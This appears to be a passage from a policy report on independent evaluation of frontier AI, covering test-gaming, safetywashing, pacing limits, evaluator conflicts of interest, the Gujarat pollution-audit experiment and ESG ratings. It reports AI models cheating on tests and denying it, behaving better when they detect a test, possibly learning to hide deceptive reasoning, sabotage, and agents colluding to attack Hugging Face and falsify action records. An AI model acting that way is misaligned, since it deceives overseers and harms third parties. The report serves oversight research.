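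Capability tests have a different flaw, which is that models can cheat on them and look more capable than they are. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations. A model that gets the answer by exploiting a flaw in the test may be unable to do the task the test was meant to measure. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five frontier models AISI checked on hacking tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked. Finding a way around the rules can be dangerous in itself, so a tester should record it separately and not just delete the score.

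Evaluators are trying to make tests harder to recognise. AISI built a tool that imitates real working conditions. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, gave four models simulated work as research assistants at a frontier developer. They looked for sabotage and also examined how well the models could tell a test from real work, which helps readers judge how far to trust a good result. More realistic tests may not be enough, though, if models improve at spotting tests faster than testers improve at disguising them. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators also need access to a model's internals, partly because a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it.

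### Looking at how a model was trained

Another way around the problem is to examine the model before it has learned to hide anything. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) proposes that outsiders study the later stages of training as well as the finished model. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo thinks a tester could miss this in a finished model if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations. A version from halfway through training might not yet have learned to choose so carefully.

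Apollo describes three kinds of assessment, which require progressively more sensitive information or a different kind of cooperation:

| Assessment | What outsiders examine | What they might find | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint tests | Versions of the model saved during training, including their written reasoning | A dangerous tendency that later disappears from view | Rivals could copy the model's abilities if enough of the reasoning leaked |
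| Data inspections | Training examples, practice tasks, scoring rules and the model's attempts | Whether training actually rewarded the tendency | Assessors would learn trade secrets they can't forget |
| Process reviews | A log of the problems the developer noticed and how it responded | Whether repeated fixes taught the model to conceal a problem | Nobody knows how much fixing is too much |

Process reviews address a danger that is easy to miss because each fix can look sensible. Suppose a developer sees its model write that it will deceive the people grading it. The developer trains the model on examples with nicer reasoning, and the remark disappears. After 20 such fixes, the model may be honest, or it may have learned not to write such things down. A tester who sees only the finished model would get a clean result either way, but a reviewer with the log would at least see the 20 fixes.

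Some evidence suggests that versions from the same training run can differ a lot. MINT describes an Apollo study of saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one scenario about breaking a promise, a late version chose what it thought the grader wanted over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier version. This shows that a tendency can grow during training, but not that it later becomes invisible, which is the step Apollo's argument depends on most.

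A real incident better shows what outsiders can miss. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training. MINT reports that, by OpenAI's own analysis, complex cheating had become more common in one of the training runs behind the agents' model, and that training then reinforced it. The researchers therefore could not examine the part of training where a warning may have been visible.

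Apollo expects these assessments to cause little delay, because outsiders can work during training. But it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect then, and it notes that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments. Assessors therefore have no known case on which to check their methods. They cannot easily develop those methods without access, and developers have little reason to give access to people with unproven methods. Apollo suggests that developers start by giving access to old training runs or small slices of data. It also plans to offer these assessments itself, so it has an interest in persuading developers that testing the finished model is not enough.

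### Safety scores that rise with ability

Even an accurate safety score can mislead if it mostly reflects how capable a model is. Ren and colleagues named this problem in *Safetywashing* (2024). They used ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning to give each of many models a single capability score, then compared those scores with the models' results on safety benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks closely tracked capability. A developer could therefore build a larger model for commercial reasons and present its higher score as progress on safety.

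A safety benchmark can still be useful when its scores correlate closely with capability. A more capable chatbot that makes fewer medical mistakes puts fewer patients at risk. The correlation matters mainly when someone wants to know whether spending on safety has achieved anything, since the score might have risen just as much without it. Not every safety score rose with capability, because models with more general knowledge also tended to know more about weapons.

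Ren and colleagues studied models that are now long out of date, and later results are more mixed. AISI found that Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by refusing to help with safety research much less often, but it continued sabotage about twice as often as the earlier Opus 4.6. Averaging the two results into one safety score could have hidden the worse one. AISI was testing for misbehaviour, not for Ren and colleagues' correlation, so its results are only indirect evidence on their claim.

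peralice's work suggests a newer form of safetywashing, in which recognising tests is the ability that raises the score. Across a larger set of tasks designed to tempt models into cheating, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. That looks like a big improvement in honesty. But on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, Fable 5.2 cheated anyway, and peralice's impression was that it lied and exploited weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5. If that impression is right, much of the improvement came from spotting the traps. A vendor could honestly advertise the lower figure, and customers would get less benefit than it implies.

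### A yardstick for slowing down

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers openly use a measure of capability to decide when to stop and wait for safety work to catch up. He suggested "common limits" based on perplexity, among other measures. As quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), developers would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, wrote that the company had already paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position.

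Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Developers calculate it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word). A perplexity of 2 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token is the same as for a choice between two equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report its natural logarithm, called the loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2. A lower loss generally means a more capable model.

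This yardstick is appealing because it is a specific number that OpenAI has already tracked across 13 models. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. A company would find it harder to argue with a number than with a vague promise to make an adequate case for safety. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree with that comparison and think such a limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

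On 4 December, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that the measure is easy to game because a developer can change the number through how it arranges training and formats the test. The measure also ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good answers. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on Anthropic's index of capability, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

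Even honest developers could get different numbers for models that predict text equally well. Suppose two companies' models each have a total loss of 120 on the same passage. One company's software divides the passage into 150 tokens and the other's into 200, so their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6. If the industry forbids any loss below 0.7, only the company with the smaller tokens has broken the rule. Davidmanheim thinks this would be a real problem, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. The companies could correct for it by dividing by the number of letters instead, but their figures still wouldn't be comparable unless they also agreed on the text, because each now measures loss on its own private code.

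Kaplan works for a competitor that the limit would also bind, but readers can judge his objections without trusting him. Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki himself listed two problems, that companies are hard to compare and that the limit leaves out progress after pretraining. Kaplan also warned that a limit could lead developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous than the pretraining it replaced. He would combine several measures, including one of how well models evade monitoring. None of these would give the probability that a particular model will hurt someone, though evading monitoring is much closer to a danger than predicting text is.

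### Which harms the tests look for

Even with all these improvements, testers could still end up measuring only a few harms very well. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue that independent assessment is developing around frontier models and catastrophic risks, and neglecting what happens when ordinary organisations use AI. The same model might draft emails for one company and screen job applicants for another. A finding that it won't help anyone make a nerve agent applies to both companies, but doesn't show whether the screening software wrongly rejects applicants.

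Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to a specific version, purpose and group of users. A hospital that buys a product tested in a bank could not rely on the bank's result, and neither could rely on a result for last year's model. This would make assessments more relevant, but many more of them would be needed. Kalkar and colleagues accept that many uses would not need an outside assessor, because internal testing or existing rules can be enough.

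Their best evidence for a narrow focus comes from American legislation. As of October 2026, all three measures they list that would require regular outside assessment of frontier models or their developers concentrated on catastrophic risk. They also cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent risk of a disaster that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. If a faulty benefits system wrongly took $2,000 from each of 20,000 families, the $40 million loss would be 4% of that damage threshold. It would also fall outside the draft's scope, which covers only dangers involving weapons, hacking or loss of control over a model. Connecticut's pilot scheme is broader, since its assessors will examine AI systems against risk standards set by the state.

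*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), warns that assessment, if badly designed, could easily neglect the harms that most affect people or protect companies more than the public. It also notes that current proposals cover AI systems ranging from simple ones with well-defined uses to complex models, so the narrow focus is not inevitable.

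Changing who pays would not necessarily widen the focus of the tests. In *Third-Party Evals*, a speaker from the evaluator Harmony Intelligence said its projects typically measured one catastrophic risk in a frontier model. Its clients included a government and a research funder as well as two AI developers. Kalkar and colleagues, who also want to separate payment from evaluation, quote the CDT researchers' worry that evaluators and developers' staff share social circles and "similar schools of thought" about AI's dangers. Evaluators who share developers' views could sincerely choose the same narrow set of tests even if a foundation paid for every test.

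The people who design a test also decide what counts as harm. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a test's technical rigour from its fit with the place where people will use the system. In a 2025 joint exercise between national AI institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. A test without such tasks could be large, careful and repeatable and still not show whether an AI agent would help someone commit fraud in Nairobi.

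None of this proves that work on catastrophic risk has crowded out work on ordinary harm. Kalkar and colleagues make an argument about institutions and do not show that the same money or people would otherwise have gone to ordinary harm. Some of them work for organisations that promote independent evaluation, which would probably gain from a broader remit. The commercial market is also less focused on catastrophic risk than the legislation is, since most red-teaming and guardrail companies work on products. But these companies mainly look for attacks, so their tests and the tests for catastrophic risk could both miss a dangerous answer to an innocent question.

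### Severe risks and scarce evaluators

The main reply is that evaluators are scarce, so they should start with irreversible harms. Kalkar and colleagues themselves describe the pool of qualified people as small and include severity and reversibility among their criteria for outside assessment. Respondents to a survey they cite found independent verification useful mainly for high-risk uses, where harm would be "severe or hard to reverse" or existing oversight is too weak. The Frontier Model Forum describes a similar process, in which a model that crosses a threshold for severe harm gets further safeguards and risk evaluation.

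Severe misuse also gives testers a good reason to examine the model itself. A company that uses AI to screen applicants can commission a test of its own product, and a regulator can demand one, but a terrorist who wants help with a pathogen won't arrange a test. Testers therefore have to look for that danger in the model, before anyone knows how people will use it. Critics of this approach claim that restricting models can block useful products while doing little to prevent harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* describes this debate but does not try to settle it. The critics' argument is stronger when applied to hiring software, where most of the danger depends on how an employer uses the model.

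People are also more likely to notice ordinary harm, such as a wrong bill, without help from a specialist evaluator. However, even frequent harm can go unnoticed. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software made the decision.

The choice between these harms can depend on a probability that nobody knows. Suppose a team can spend a year on either of two jobs. Testing a frontier model would cut the yearly chance of an attack that kills 100,000 people by a tenth, and testing medical chatbots would prevent six deaths. If the chance of the attack is 1 in 1,000, testing the frontier model saves ten lives on average, more than testing the chatbots. If the chance is 1 in 10,000, it saves only one, which is fewer. A government might still choose to test the frontier model, on the grounds that one enormous disaster is worse than the same number of deaths spread over many years.

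But the two jobs often need different people. A virologist who can judge whether a model's advice would help make a pathogen has no special skill in finding out why a benefits system rejects disabled applicants. Kalkar and colleagues want teams to include people who know the setting where an organisation uses its AI, which for accessibility tests means people with disabilities. Few of these people would otherwise be testing whether frontier models could help someone make biological weapons. A government that hired them would need more money, but it would seldom have to move an evaluator off a more severe risk.

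## Do findings depend on who pays and who grants access?

A government that employs its own evaluators can decide what they examine, but in most of today's market the assessed company decides, and it often chooses and pays the evaluator too. Under this client-pays model, an evaluator that reports bad news risks losing the next contract. The best evidence on how much this distorts findings comes from audits of factory pollution in western India, where researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual emissions.

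### Readings just under the limit

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could pollute heavily have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hires and pays an auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the factory's smoke and wastewater, and report the readings to the factory and the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment in which they and the regulator tried a different system. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions to the new system and kept the rest on the old one as a control group.

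| | Control group | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid, and how much | The plant, about $480 an audit on average | A central fund, $900 an audit |
| Rechecks | None that the auditor expected | Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of readings, typically about ten days later |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, a fee of $700 to $1,050, depending on how closely the auditor's readings matched the rechecks |

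Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked some control plants without warning the auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of control plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles such as soot. The colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had put 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, but only 19% of the rechecks fell in that range. If the plants had been aiming to comply as cheaply as possible, the rechecks would have clustered there too.

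Duflo and colleagues found the same pattern across other pollutants. These are approximate shares of all the readings they compared:

| System | Within the limit, according to rechecks | Within the limit, according to auditors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 56% | 85% | 29 points |
| New system | 62% | 67% | 5 points |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and still found higher reported pollution under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on recruiting more honest auditors.

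The plants also polluted less. The researchers surveyed both groups about six months after the last audit visits and found that average pollution under the new system had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations, a modest drop compared with the usual variation in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. These penalties were a serious threat, since the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment.

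These were compliance audits, but the rule they checked limited something harmful, so an honest reading also showed the regulator how much danger a plant posed. If the rule had only required each plant to hold three inspections a year, honest auditors would have recorded the inspections accurately, and the regulator would have learned nothing more about the smoke. The same reform applied to a pledge to "conduct red-teaming" could make the reports more truthful without making them measure risk.

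### Four changes at once

The experiment can't show that companies should never pay their own auditors, because every plant in the new system got all the changes at once. To isolate the effect of who pays, the researchers would have needed another group of plants that still chose their own auditors at the old price, without rechecks or bonuses, but with the money coming from a central fund.

The researchers' cost estimates suggest that the higher fee alone would not have been enough. Travelling to a plant, taking samples and analysing them cost an auditor about $520. The new system raised the average fee by only about $420, so an auditor who switched from inventing readings to measuring would have lost about $100 per plant. The second-year bonuses were also too small. An auditor in the least accurate quarter earned $350 less per audit than one in the most accurate half, but measuring cost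 more than that. Costs varied, so some auditors did make more money by being honest. The others probably worried that the regulator would drop them from the scheme or take away their certification if the rechecks exposed them.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depended on one another. Without rechecks, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe. With rechecks but no random assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. With random assignment at the old price, many auditors could not have afforded to take the readings. The researchers also found some evidence, from outside the randomised comparison, that the accuracy bonuses helped by themselves.

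None of these changes dealt with plants that ran cleanly only for the inspection. Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters properly for one day, and an honest auditor would record low emissions. AI evaluators face the same problem with models that behave better when they detect a test, and paying the evaluators differently would not solve it.

### Shopping for a rating

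Clients who choose their assessor can bias the published findings even if every assessor is honest. Suppose a company wants a credit rating before it borrows money, and three agencies put its chance of default at 1%, 2% and 3%. If the company hires only the first agency, investors see an estimate of 1%, when the average of the three is 2%.

Agencies may also bend their ratings to keep clients. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement with rating agencies that required clients to pay upfront. An agency could then earn something even if a client disliked its assessment, but clients still chose which agencies to approach.

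An AI developer can shop in the same way, by inviting back whichever evaluator found the fewest problems. Developers currently have fewer evaluators to choose from than borrowers have rating agencies, at least for the hardest tests of frontier models, but this will change if the market grows as its supporters hope.

### Outsiders inside the company

In September 2026, after AI agents had attacked real websites during hacking tests, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess both its training methods and its finished models. Kalkar and colleagues report that OpenAI made a similar commitment, with access to models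 before deployment.

Anthropic announced its first steps on 15 October. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team had started to receive this access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It said evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally.

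Accenture is the hardest to judge by that standard. Kalkar and colleagues describe its arrangement with Anthropic as a partnership to create a full-service evaluation practice, and cite it as an example of a developer commissioning and paying for the work. A large consulting firm could survive losing Anthropic's fee more easily than a small evaluator, but it might also want other work from Anthropic. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. This is a reason for Accenture to disclose any other business it does with Anthropic, but not evidence that Accenture has softened a finding.

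Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges objects that a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the company, and argues that the arrangement could reduce oversight by making a regulator seem unnecessary. The objection about authority is persuasive, but an evaluator without authority can still find and publish something embarrassing, as METR later did.

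Evaluators and developers already disagree about how much evaluators may publish. Evaluators want outsiders to be able to check their reasoning, while developers want to protect trade secrets and information that attackers could use. Kalkar and colleagues warn that this tension threatens the independence of the evaluations. Anthropic's solution is to show evaluators confidential material and have them publish evidence and "reasoned conclusions", so the quality of the arrangement depends on how much evidence they publish with their conclusions.

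### Evaluators that take no fee

METR and AVERI, unlike commercial evaluators, refuse developers' money but accept free use of their models.

| Evaluator | Money from developers | Other support from developers | What it could lose after a harsh finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | None for its assessments | Access, staff time and free use of models | Future access |
| AVERI | No cash from frontier companies or their executives | Free use of models from six companies | Future access and free use |
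| Commercial evaluators | Fees from any developer that hires them | Whatever access the contract provides | The next contract and future access |

An evaluator that wants to study frontier models depends on developers for access even when its funders cover every salary. METR used about $400,000 worth of free OpenAI credits in its August investigation. It could probably have paid for them itself, since it reported that month that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it could not have bought OpenAI's internal transcripts from anyone else.

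California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because "we want them to let us back in", according to Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026). She was mainly worried about evaluators who sign contracts with the companies they assess, but the remark applies equally to unpaid ones. METR has some protection because it has worked with five developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so losing one would not end its work.

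Evaluators that refuse fees can still have personal ties to developers. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also left to join METR. AI companies and safety officials reply that the research community has always been small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. An evaluator with no such ties might have too little experience to notice what a developer had left out.

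Readers can allow for these conflicts only if they know about them, and evaluation reports have rarely mentioned them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 20 reports on frontier systems from 2023 to 2025, written by developers and by outsiders. It scored each report 0, 1 or 2 on how fully it covered various subjects. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators had tested, but only 0.35 for the access and resources they had, and 0.15 for how they were chosen and paid. Seventeen of the 20 reports scored zero on that last subject, including all three from METR. These scores measure disclosure, so a low one does not mean that anyone behaved badly. METR's 2026 reports are far more open about payment, free credits, scope and redactions.

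### What OpenAI left out of scope

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to message one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Agents also researched how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications.

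These findings are unflattering to OpenAI, but the company had limited the questions. The agreed scope excluded the behaviour's origins in training, so outsiders could not check OpenAI's own account of how training had reinforced the cheating. It also excluded possible remedies, earlier incidents, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure and the quality of the company's internal investigation.

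OpenAI also had much control over which evidence METR could publish. It could redact any non-public information beyond the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR was able to disclose this restriction, and it stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

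OpenAI loosened some of the limits during the investigation. It had planned to host the three investigators for two days, but invited them back for two more days after they questioned, in their first report, how it had assembled the data. In their second report, they pointed out that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. In this case criticism led to more access, which is good evidence that METR did not have to flatter OpenAI.

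But METR also admitted that its need for access had affected the report. The investigators knew a harsh report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They wrote that this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, although they stood by their main conclusions. METR had taken no fee, so the pressure came from wanting companies to cooperate next time, which an evaluator could feel even if no company made a threat.

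### A disagreement with much of the evidence missing

METR has criticised Anthropic several times while relying on it for access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed what Anthropic's February risk report said about the automation of AI research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR thought a survey about the use of Anthropic's model provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed questions. Anthropic nevertheless let METR staff work inside the company from August.

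With that access, METR could see that Anthropic was less certain in private than its public report suggested. In the public report, released in August, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but still called it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, which as a measurement is hardly different from 2.

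In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outside reviewer without the private report would have had much less basis for saying so.

METR published its own estimate on the same day in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic over eleven weeks, and they held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,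 but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to say that Anthropic had done so. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up, which is plausible because a detailed account of how AI accelerates research would be valuable to a competitor. Readers can't check whether every redaction was necessary, though METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

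The redactions make it harder to assess METR's estimate. METR found that progress had become 1.9 times as fast on Anthropic's own index of capability. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the figures might differ because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Readers might learn a lot about which explanation is right from Anthropic's internal data, but they have to rely largely on METR's judgement of it.

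Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, had warned about this problem in September. Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it was premature to talk so much about "verifying" and "auditing" safety when nobody had settled on methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. If evaluators publish only their verdicts, other researchers cannot find mistakes in the methods or develop a standard from them. In Gujarat, a college could repeat an auditor's reading with the same kind of equipment, but nobody outside Anthropic can repeat METR's assessment unless the company grants similar access again.

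These disagreements show that an evaluator can contradict a company that controls its access, but we can't tell from them how often evaluators hold back, because we see only the criticism that is published.

### Which remedies copy Gujarat

Most proposals for making AI evaluators more independent copy one or two parts of the Gujarat system.

| Remedy | Part of the Gujarat reform it copies | Main weakness |
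|---|---|---|
| A pooled fund chooses and pays evaluators | Outside assignment and central payment | Developers could withdraw their money or refuse access |
| The developer pays but does not choose | Outside assignment only | The developer could bargain over the fee or offer other work |
| Evaluators rotate | None, because the old system already limited repeat audits | Developers could still choose a lenient successor |
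| A second team repeats some tests | Rechecks | The second team needs the same access |
| Evaluators have a right to publish | None, because auditors in both groups reported to the regulator | Developers could reveal less to the evaluators |

Koivula and Tlaie make the most complete proposal for a pooled fund. Each large developer would contribute about 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that this would have been $10 million to $50 million for each of the leading companies in 2025. An independent non-profit would choose and pay the evaluators. Two contributions at the top of that range would exceed what METR raised in six months, so funding need not be an obstacle.

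This fund would be less independent than the one in Gujarat, where the researchers raised the money for the study and none of it came from the plants. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. If contributions stayed voluntary, developers who disliked the fund's evaluators could stop paying, and the fund might start to avoid evaluators who upset too many of its members. A single developer would have less influence than it has over an evaluator it hires directly, but the developers as a group could still have a lot.

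AVERI's Miles Brundage has also raised pooled funding, along with a simpler rule that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT. Under this rule, a reputation for leniency would no longer win an evaluator clients. The outside body would have to set the fee as well as choose the evaluator. Otherwise a developer could force the price below the cost of a proper test, as plants under Gujarat's old system apparently did. The body would also need enough evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms in each year of the experiment, whereas only a few organisations could carry out a deep assessment of a frontier developer.

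Koivula and Tlaie also want evaluators to rotate after a set period, as auditors of companies listed in Britain must. The evidence from Gujarat gives little support for relying on rotation alone. The state's old rules barred an audit firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and false reporting was still common. The experiment did not test rotation, so the reports might have been worse without the rule. But an auditor who had to leave one plant still needed to attract another, and a reputation for leniency helped. Rotation also takes more work when a new team has to spend weeks learning how a developer works.

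AI evaluators could copy the rechecks fairly easily for standard tests. Suppose a red team makes 1,000 attempts to misuse a model and reports 20 successes. A second team repeats a random 200 of those attempts on the same version of the model. The first team reported four successes among those 200, but the second finds 30. That would give the customer strong evidence that the first team was careless or lenient. The customer could also tie part of the fee to such results, which would resemble Gujarat's accuracy bonuses and, more loosely, the vigilant incentives that Bova and colleagues modelled. But repeating the same attacks would not reveal dangers that those attacks miss. An assessment like METR's at Anthropic would be much harder to recheck, because it rests on interviews and judgement as well as tests.

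A right to publish would limit developers' power to redact evaluators' findings. Gujarat's auditors did not have this problem, because their reports went to the regulator under both systems. A plant could pay for false numbers, but it had no right to redact the report. METR's agreements go part of the way by letting it reveal that redactions exist and whether they matter. A stronger agreement could let evaluators send the complete evidence to a government body. This would keep the evidence from competitors while letting someone other than the developer check the conclusions. Koivula and Tlaie suggest a protected channel for evaluators to report interference, with penalties for companies that retaliate. It would be difficult to punish a company that merely declined to invite an evaluator back, because the company could always give another reason.

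The Gujarat reform also relied on a legal duty that voluntary AI evaluation lacks. A plant that failed to submit an audit risked being closed or losing its water and electricity, and the rules specified which pollutants the auditor had to measure. Even so, about 30% of the plants in the sample submitted no audit in a typical year. A developer that has only made a pledge faces no such penalty for refusing an evaluator or excluding a subject such as training, and changing who pays the evaluator would not give the evaluator a right of access.

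## Do scores follow real harm? The evidence from ESG ratings

An evaluator can be free of pressure from the companies it assesses and still produce scores that are a poor guide to harm. Ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance are a good test of this because investors pay for most of them, so a rater usually loses no fee by giving an oil company a terrible score. If the scores still don't track the damage companies do, conflicts of interest can't be the whole explanation.

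An ESG rater collects information about a company, turns it into dozens or hundreds of indicators, and combines these into one score. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) traces ESG rating to the 1980s, when its customers were specialists such as religious investors. By 2020, 3,038 investors with over $100 trillion in combined assets had signed a commitment to use ESG information in their decisions. By then, large financial firms had bought several early raters, much as security firms have since bought red-teaming start-ups.

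### Risk to a company and harm to others

Some ESG scores estimate how much money environmental and social problems could cost a company, while others try to measure how much harm the company does to everyone else. Suppose a chemical plant legally releases a solvent into a river, and the resulting illness and lost fishing cost the villages downstream $2 million a year. If there is a 1% chance each year that a court will make the company pay, its expected cost is $20,000 a year. The plant could reasonably get a good score from a rater that looks at the company's finances and a very bad one from a rater that looks at harm to the villagers.

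MSCI, one of the largest raters, says its ESG ratings measure how well companies manage financially relevant risks. A saver who buys a fund with a high ESG score may well assume that its companies do less damage. The same confusion could easily arise with AI. A bank might call its chatbot low-risk because customers are unlikely to sue, even if the chatbot gives some of them bad advice and they never find out.

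### Six raters and 924 companies

Berg and colleagues compared the scores that six raters (KLD, Sustainalytics, Moody's ESG, S&P Global, Refinitiv and MSCI) gave the same 924 companies in 2014. A correlation of 1 would mean that two raters' scores rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean that they had no such relationship. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. At that average, one rater's scores account for only about 29% (0.54 squared) of the variation in another's. They got very similar results for 2017, when they left out KLD.

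Some companies that Sustainalytics placed in its top 10% scored below average with other raters. This comparison should make the disagreement look small, because Sustainalytics agreed with the other raters more closely than anyone else did. An investor choosing between two funds could get opposite advice depending on which rater the fund manager subscribed to.

The raters agreed most about the environment, with an average correlation of 0.53, and least about governance, which covers matters such as boards and executive pay, at 0.30. Much of the information about governance is public, but Berg and colleagues found that raters could disagree even about simple public facts.

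### Scope, measurement and weight

Raters can disagree about which issues count (scope), how to score each issue (measurement) and how much each issue matters (weight). For example, two raters might assess the chemical company. The first gives it 30 out of 100 for pollution, based on the tonnes of solvent it releases, 60 for its treatment of workers and 20 for its tax record. Pollution and treatment of workers each count for 40% of the total and tax counts for 20%, so the company scores 40 overall.

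The second rater gives it 80 for pollution because it has a detailed written policy. This rater also gives it 60 for its treatment of workers, but ignores tax and weights pollution at 75% and workers at 25%. The company scores 75. Changing the first rater's method one step at a time shows where the gap comes from:

| Change to the first rater's method | New score | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
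| None | 40 | |
| Ignore tax | 45 | Scope |
| Score pollution by the written policy | 70 | Measurement |
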